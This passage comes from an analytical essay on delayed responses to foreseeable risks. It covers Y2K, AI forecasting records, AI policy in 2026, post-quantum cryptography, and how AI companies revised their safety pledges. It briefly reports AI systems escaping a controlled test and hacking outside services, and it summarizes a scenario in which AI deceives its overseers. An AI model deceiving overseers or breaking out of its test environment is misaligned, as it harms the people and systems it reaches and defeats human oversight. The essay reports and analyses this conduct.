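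He would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and the rest only if they failed, a policy called "fix on failure". Suppose it costs 10 to check and repair a system in advance, and one in ten unrepaired systems would fail. Advance repair pays only if a failure would cost more than 100. An error in air traffic control could easily cost that much, but a wrong date on a bus ticket would not.

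Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. He pointed out again in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), that many organizations had begun their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they finished their repairs. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

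That conclusion is too confident. If critical failures were rare and independent, and the expected number for 1999 was one, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none that year, and about two would follow in 2000. Financial software is also weak evidence about the chips inside machinery. But the evidence on chips supported Quiggin too. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

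The Senate committee replied that countries that seemed to have done little had done more than outsiders realized, especially in the last two months. They could use diagnostic software, test results and repairs that others had already paid for. A small firm running a standard accounting package might need only its supplier's upgrade. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pressed their host countries to prepare. Some organizations turned their computers' clocks back, while others kept extra staff ready or switched to manual work.

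Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, added that some people abroad had been too embarrassed to report failures, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee's list for Italy includes problems in 20 small towns and a court in Bari that lost its 1999 data. These failures were far less severe than the travel warnings implied.

Quiggin answers that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same and saved much of the A$12 billion it spent. He is probably right about Australia, but the software makers could not wait for someone else to repair their products. Shared repairs also explain what happened to small firms better than what happened to Italian banks and ministries, which presumably had old programs of their own.

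Repairing critical systems in advance was probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of chips and minor systems was not. Nobody can say what share of the money was wasted because, as Quiggin complains, neither the American nor the Australian government properly compared costs with benefits. Both sides were also defending positions they had taken before 2000. The committee had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had published a skeptical newspaper article in September 1999. By then it was too late to save most of the money, since US agencies had been due to finish repairing critical systems that March.

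If organizations did overspend, fear of blame may explain it. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed might lose a job if that proved wrong, and would gain little otherwise. Arguing for repairing everything in advance carried almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) made the point in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* with a parable about a town that hires rat preventers and then, seeing no rats, complains about the bill. Factory managers in a capability trap usually have the opposite incentive, to skimp on prevention.

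### Why Y2K was easier than most problems

Organizations knew how to fix the problem as well as when it would occur. As The New York Review of Books explained, programmers had to find every two-digit year and expand it to four digits by adding "19" or "20". A consultant quoted in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) said this was "not rocket science", but was the largest project computer departments had ever undertaken. Some programmers used a shortcut called windowing, in which a program reads two-digit years below a chosen number, such as 30, as belonging to the 2000s. With that cutoff, the program can't handle dates after 2029 correctly.

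The repair also threatened little existing profit. A bank that fixed the dates in its software kept the same customers and charged them the same fees, whereas a newspaper that moved its job advertisements online gave up most of the income from them. Software suppliers and consultants made money from the work. An organization that skipped the repair would suffer much of the damage itself, so it had less reason to leave others to pay for it.

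The White House budget office told GAO that Y2K, a finite problem with a fixed deadline, was much simpler than computer security, where the threats keep changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unusual but thought strong central leadership would help with other problems too.

Yet almost nobody acted on Bemer's second warning in 1979, when the deadline, the repair and the small threat to profits were much the same as in the late 1990s. Courts, regulators and Congress put pressure on managers only in the last few years before 2000.

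## Governments and forecasts of advanced AI

The year 2000 problem had a known date, but governments have only forecasts for advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about both the timing and the danger. Many forecasts from the past two years were wrong, mostly because AI improved faster than the forecasters expected.

### The record of AI forecasts

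In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared 18 months of predictions with the results (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

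In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test. The evaluator METR measures task length as the time a person would need for the longest tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
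| Task length | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

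Todd expected more of AI than most people did, so the typical forecaster missed the first two results by even more. He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether a faster trend that had begun the year before would last, so he often predicted something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 12% after two more years, while doubling every six months gives 64%.

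Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose forecasters did well on FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 against an actual score of 40.7%. Its forecasts were about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The Cybench error is a problem for governments because hacking is one of the AI abilities they worry about most.

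The table probably exaggerates how many separate surprises there were. Scores in mathematics and programming rose together because the same models improved, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large error than to several independent ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and some of them were his own. Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. He and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

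For a government, whether a forecast is too early or too late matters more than how far off it is. McKinsey and Kodak's market researchers both predicted the right change but expected it too soon. An official who knew those cases might have learned to add a few years to any technological forecast, which would have made most AI forecasts worse.

But forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting harm. In the inequality for early action, faster progress mainly reduces r, the share of the loss that a late response could still avoid. It is much weaker evidence about p, the probability of a disaster, or L, how bad the disaster would be. Nobody has scored forecasts of p or L, because the disasters they concern have not happened.

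### AI 2027 and its readers

The best-known warning of this period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and improving so quickly that people may lose control of them. According to Axios' *First look*, the scenario caused a stir among AI researchers and journalists, and Vice President JD Vance read it.

The scenario has been one of the more accurate forecasts so far. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it predicted. At that speed, an event forecast for two years after publication would arrive three to ten months late. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But these early results do little to confirm the later part of the scenario, which would matter far more to a government.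 In that part, AI systems automate their own development and deceive the people in charge.

So at least one very senior politician, Vance, had a detailed warning in 2025. At a White House event in September 2026, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He had read the scenario, but he may not have believed it, or he may have believed it and thought that regulation would make things worse.

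The AI Futures Project has since moved from predicting to recommending. In July 2026 it called for governments to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040 through an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would actually be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

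In Britain, too, both the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, warned about AI in the week before December 7, 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A lack of warnings can no longer explain why governments fail to act.

### What governments had done by early December 2026

The main American measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

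The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

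Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. By contrast, bank supervisors preparing for the Y2K computer problem set deadlines for finishing the tests.

Congress has produced many bills but no law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills passed committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy planned a bill requiring an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and his Democratic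 co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that existed by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would write the Trump administration's current practice into law. If they are right, the government already has more influence over releases than the text of the Accord suggests, but no statute defines that influence.

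The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others, and let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed the draft on the day of that comparison, those measures would have started in June 2028. The best FrontierMath score rose from at most 24% to 94% between the start of 2025 and September 2026, a period only slightly longer than that 18-month delay.

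Congress is unlikely to pass any of the three bills before its current session ends in early January, when pending bills lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Two Republicans led the FRONTIER Act in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but Jay Obernolte, its original sponsor, has not formally joined the new version.

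The European Union's AI Act, proposed by the European Commission in 2021 and published in July 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that could affect safety or people's rights. It also regulates general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025. In August 2026, enforcement began for the rules already in effect.

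The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Council of the EU gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for uses that the law lists separately, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell companies how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

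Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the postponement from the other side. He argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the EU used the 2026 changes to delay the rules without fixing this. Neither side's criticism applies directly to the most capable general-purpose models, because the EU kept their rules on schedule.

Britain has no general AI law. In October 2026 the government announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

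Days later, the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But in early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law, telling the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models.

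On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His deadline looks very optimistic, because the EU took three years to turn a proposal into a law even with a parliament and a legal system already in place.

### What is holding governments back

Disbelief probably explains some of the earlier delay. In July 2026, Axios described the Trump administration as having only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, and the Accord followed about two months later. If disbelief were the only obstacle, governments that came to believe the warnings would have passed binding rules, but Britain's government has issued its own warnings and still rejects an AI law. The best evidence of what officials believed would be their private risk estimates and their spending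 to protect their own systems.

Politicians seldom win votes by preventing disasters, but restricting AI appears to be popular even before any disaster has happened. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Hashim and colleagues also cite a poll, commissioned by their own publication, in which voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

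People can hold an opinion on AI without letting it decide their vote, and a politician can take the popular position by introducing a bill without being held responsible for its effects. If voters influence AI legislation, members of Congress in close races should support AI bills more often than members with safe seats. If there is no such difference, that may be because AI matters less to voters than prices or health care, regardless of what they tell pollsters.

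Industry lobbying is a more obvious barrier for AI than it was for pandemic planning, because AI companies would bear much of the cost of regulation. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, to $175 million. It also says that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully pressed to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models on which other AI products depend. The companies could easily afford to spend more on lobbying. One estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion, about 3,000 times the Brussels lobbying figure.

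Spending totals can't show what lobbying achieved, because an industry may spend most when it expects to lose. Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence. If companies are getting their way, the provisions that cost them the most should disappear as a vote approaches. So far the American bills have instead become less favorable to companies. The sponsors of the July version of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift, but it is weak evidence that lobbyists lack influence, because they have less reason to fight a bill that no one has scheduled for a vote.

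Rivalry with China can stop the US government from acting even if its officials fully believe the warnings. Suppose that each country can slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that slows down alone gets 0 while its rival gets 2. If the probability that the other side will slow down is q, slowing down is better when

3q > 2q + (1 − q), which is the same as q > 1/2

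In this case, inspections that convince each side that the other is complying could lead to a deal. But if winning the race is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is always better, no matter how sure each country is that the other is complying, so inspections alone would not help. The AI Futures Project assumes something like the first case in its proposal for a verified slowdown, because it treats superintelligence as dangerous to whoever builds it. Chatham House describes governments that behave as if they were in the second case, competing for a strategic advantage that their rivals could not match.

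It also says that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. An offer of checks that did not reveal those secrets would help to show whether a country was refusing because it distrusted the other side's promises or because it wanted to win. If China or the United States still refused, it would probably be because it wanted to win.

The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

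Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation for Britain, which is not competing for the lead. Reynolds's concern was access to foreign models. In the inequality, r may be small for a country acting alone, because foreign companies develop most of the models, and C may be high if those companies respond by withholding them. His argument has some merit, but the EU passed an AI law anyway, and Chatham House reports that most major AI companies agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so its experience doesn't show that Britain could safely do the same.

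A lack of expertise should cause trouble even after politicians agree to act, as roughly happened with the EU's standards. Chatham House writes that regulators generally lack the computing power and specialists to evaluate the most capable models independently, so they depend on what developers tell them or let them see. Safety institutes have more specialists than most regulators, but much smaller budgets than the companies whose models they test.

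The standards may be late for reasons other than a shortage of experts, however. If Raposo is right that the EU demanded too much, even a well-staffed committee would have struggled to turn the EU's rules into technical instructions. Comparing simple standards with ambitious ones could help show which explanation is right. The first standard to appear covers how AI providers manage quality, an area with many precedents in other industries. This slightly favors Raposo's explanation.

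Chatham House expects lasting international rules to come only after a crisis, when doing nothing would clearly cause more political damage than coordinating. It made this prediction when the US government still preferred to shield companies from any regulation. The Accord shows that some change is possible without a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, but it is voluntary and national, so it doesn't contradict a prediction about lasting international rules.

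### The case for waiting

Governments may also be waiting for good reasons. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between developing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. Rapid progress in methods does not make the later stages equally fast. Nearly 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and large gains in factory productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories around electric power. AI also spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis looked accurate in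 its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, its use accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

Todd's results fit this argument better than they first appear to. AI passed the tests much sooner than people expected, but GDP and employment hardly changed. If harm depends on widespread use, governments will see the harm developing and have time to respond. In the earlier calculation of the value of waiting, r would fall slowly, and a government could learn more before spending money or restricting anyone.

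Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual argument for early action, which multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would cause. They write that "AI risk probabilities lack meaningful epistemic foundations", because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise model of the risk. Experts' estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. They add that governments need a strong justification for restricting people's freedom, and that a guess reasonable people can reject does not provide one.

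A government can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate a probability. If it declines to spend 20 to avoid 300 of harm, it is acting as though the probability were below 7%, whether or not anyone writes that figure down. But Narayanan and Kapoor make the good point that nobody knows the cost of acting or the size of the harm either. A measure might even increase the danger. They think licensing could do this by concentrating powerful AI in a few companies, so that many products would share the same weaknesses and fewer outsiders could study them.

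The most important disagreement is over whether AI has to spread through the economy before it can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the risks come mainly from its use, not its development. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models of theirs had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No one outside the companies had to adopt those models for the discovery to matter. But the companies told the US government before telling the public, and withheld their methods. This fits another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that AI which finds security flaws tends to help defenders more than attackers. The outcome might have been worse if a criminal group had made the discovery first.

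Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor support "no regret" measures, which would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems and more technical expertise in government. They oppose compromise for its own sake, because a policy halfway between two theories of AI may fail under both. They want resilience, the capacity to limit damage from events that nobody predicted. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns against "the false comfort of prediction".

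Some of their critics accept similar policies for opposite reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defenses while its adversaries get better at attacking.

This standard supports some provisions of the bills in Congress much more clearly than others. The incident reporting and transparency rules in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would be useful whether AI turns out to be like electricity or far more dangerous. The licensing in the MONITOR Act would not meet the standard, because Narayanan and Kapoor think it would do harm if AI is a normal technology. No-regret measures still take money and staff time, and a badly designed reporting rule could overwhelm a small agency with reports of trivial incidents. But Congress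 has not passed even these measures, and uncertainty about the forecasts is a poor reason for not doing so.

### The slow switch to new cryptography

The switch to quantum-resistant cryptography is a useful comparison because experts agreed on both the danger and the remedy. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. Nobody could build such a machine at the time or predict when one would be built. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first standards for them in August 2024.

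Another mathematician, Michele Mosca, proposed a simple rule for deciding when to switch. An organization is already late if

x + y > z

where x is how many years its data must stay secret, y is how long the switch will take, and z is how long it will be before someone can break the old methods. If medical records must stay private for ten years and a hospital needs eight to replace its systems, it should start 18 years before the machine arrives. The data's lifetime counts because a spy can copy encrypted messages now and read them later. The rule does not require an exact date, only a judgment about whether z could plausibly be less than 18.

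Waiting for the standards made sense. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke one of the candidate methods in about an hour on an ordinary computer, and anyone who had already adopted it would have had to start again. This reason for delay no longer applied once the standards were published in August 2024, but the work continued slowly. The White House had aimed in 2022 to remove most of the risk to federal systems by 2035. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had not finished switching when their models found the weaknesses. They then moved their target up to the first half of 2027.

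On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, The Record reported. Hashim and colleagues link this call to the two companies' discoveries. The next day, the White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. Both statements can be correct, because a network that holds secrets for decades has a large x and so needs to move well before an ordinary website does.

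The long-standing forecast was about quantum computers, but the first urgent reason to switch standards came from AI. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses do not affect the 2024 standards, so an organization that had already switched to them because of quantum computers would be protected against this threat too. By contrast, much of what Britain's pandemic planners had planned for influenza did not suit a coronavirus.

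The barriers that seem most important for AI policy were weak in this case. The new methods threatened few companies' profits, and a country could protect its own networks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The remaining obstacle was a long search through old systems, much like the repairs for the year 2000 but with no fixed date to force managers to begin.

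## AI companies and their own warnings

Several of the companies that build advanced AI have warned about it as strongly as any outsider. Such a company can be slow in two ways. It may hesitate to sell AI that threatens its existing business, much as newspapers hesitated over online job advertisements. Or it may sell AI eagerly but put off acting on the dangers its own staff foresee. Google is the best-known case of hesitating to sell. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have all made written promises about the dangers, so anyone can compare their promises with their actions.

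### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google had been building chatbots for almost ten years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* traces the work to 2013, when Larry Page, then chief executive, hired the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. A later chatbot, Meena, began as one engineer's side project. Google demonstrated it in 2020 and then renamed it LaMDA. Android Police, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that its creators urged executives to put it into products such as search. Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* describes LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better.

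Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Big Technology that the main obstacles were worries about publicity and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that had embarrassed Microsoft in 2016 by posting offensive messages. *Google won't launch ChatGPT rival because of 'reputational risk'* (2022) reports that Google's executives gave their staff similar reasons in December 2022, saying that problems such as bias and factual errors meant chatbots were not ready to replace search.

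Google soon changed course, declaring a "code red" and asking Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, for help. Search Engine Land reports that Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release and a day before Microsoft planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT. By then Google had lost many of its top AI researchers to start-ups. Some had left because they were frustrated that it would not make seemingly obvious moves, such as adding a chatbot to search, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

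An obvious explanation for the delay is that Google feared losing search revenue, another instance of the replacement effect. Google depends largely on search advertising, whereas Microsoft sells workplace software that a chatbot could improve (Fortune, 2023). TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* quotes the argument that people who get a direct answer have less reason to click around the web and return to Google.

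Nemade and the executives talked about reputation, not revenue. That is weak evidence of their motives, because caution about offensive or false answers sounds better than protecting advertising income. Microsoft is a better comparison, because it had itself been embarrassed by Tay and still put a chatbot into its search engine, where it had much less revenue to lose. But it did so only after ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate mistakes.

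Google's sudden reversal doesn't settle the question either. Once a rival was answering people's questions, holding back no longer protected Google's searches, so the pre-emption motive became stronger. The risk to its reputation had also fallen because, as TheWrap argued at the time, ChatGPT would draw much of the criticism and make people skeptical of chatbots.

The two fears also overlap, since Google's advertising income depends on people trusting its search results. Revenue was probably the main reason Google kept LaMDA out of search. Google took some steps to open up LaMDA in 2022, according to Gizmodo, but it was very careful even with small trials. Revenue explains less of that caution, because a limited trial would have drawn very few searches away from Google, while one offensive reply could have made headlines.

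Google recovered from a delay of about three years. In October 2026, its parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app, Bard's successor, had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. The number of users does not show whether a chatbot earns as much per question as search does. Kodak also won a leading share of a new market but made little profit there.

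### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to make AI behave as intended even when it is far more capable than people. The team's goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (quoted in Shapira, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*). OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

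OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the promised 20% of computing power and that company executives repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

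The pledge was vague enough to make the shortfall hard to measure. Quartz reports that, according to one person who spoke to Fortune, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 250 the following May, five units a year would be only 2% of the new total. A share of 1–2% could therefore come fairly close to the promise on the reading most generous to OpenAI. OpenAI has also said the pledge was to AI safety in general, which would let it count other teams' work.

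These readings are hard to reconcile with the refused requests. If the team had been receiving everything OpenAI owed it, its leaders would have had little reason to complain. Leike wrote when he resigned that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune (2024) reported that at least eight more safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August.

This looks like ordinary resource rigidity. OpenAI's leaders had publicly warned of the danger, so they presumably believed in it to some extent. But the team had to ask for chips that other teams also wanted, the pledge set no annual amount, and nobody outside the company could check it.

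### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause AI training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. The table summarizes later changes to the policy, as listed in the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

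| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not three. A model's ability to survive and copy itself leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stricter safeguards | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones. The early form of this ability did not justify the stricter safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to design the tests for each safety level before models reach the level below | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
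| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and misuse by outside users was the likelier danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | A careful company that paused alone could leave careless ones to set the pace |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The threshold for automated AI research requires overall progress to speed up. At least 200 employees see complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The threshold had been hard to define. Some information was too sensitive to share widely |

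Anthropic made three smaller revisions to the policy between versions 3.0 and 3.4. In one, it noted that it might still pause in cases the policy did not cover. In another, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Some of these changes were sensible corrections. Others made the policy easier to satisfy, and the timing of version 2.2 looks awkward because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first had to apply that standard. Even so, the early policy changed what the company did. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it put in place in May 2025.

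The announcement also explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. The company had expected its thresholds to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and rivals to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the result was ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

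Governments were moving slowly, and the strictest safeguards looked impossible for a single company to achieve. RAND, a research organization, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic also blamed competition. Semafor reports that one of its executives told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

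In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic for replacing hard limits with arguments that the company itself judges to be reasonable. He still preferred an open change to a quiet one made just before a release. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, so the original promise was weaker than it sounded. A company that can rewrite a promise on its own is most likely to do so when the promise becomes hard to keep.

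Anthropic rewrote the promise before it became very hard to keep. It said that it had met the existing safeguard requirements at reasonable cost, and that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". So Anthropic did act early, but on a forecast about competition.

The new policy relies more on public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to work at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was easier to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge because it had a deadline and a comparison that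 Anthropic could have failed. But Anthropic chose a goal it already thought it could probably reach.

### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. For hacking, a model would reach the Critical level if, for example, it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

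In this version, OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's dangers because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research because the hardest steps require scarce materials and secret knowledge.

The first real case under the Critical rule came in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models the company meant to release.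 Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, less than four weeks after first suspecting that the rating applied.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. Some training of Astra continued under stricter controls, while many other jobs waited for engineers to move them to more secure systems. The framework allowed development to resume once OpenAI judged that it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it was still promising to do so.

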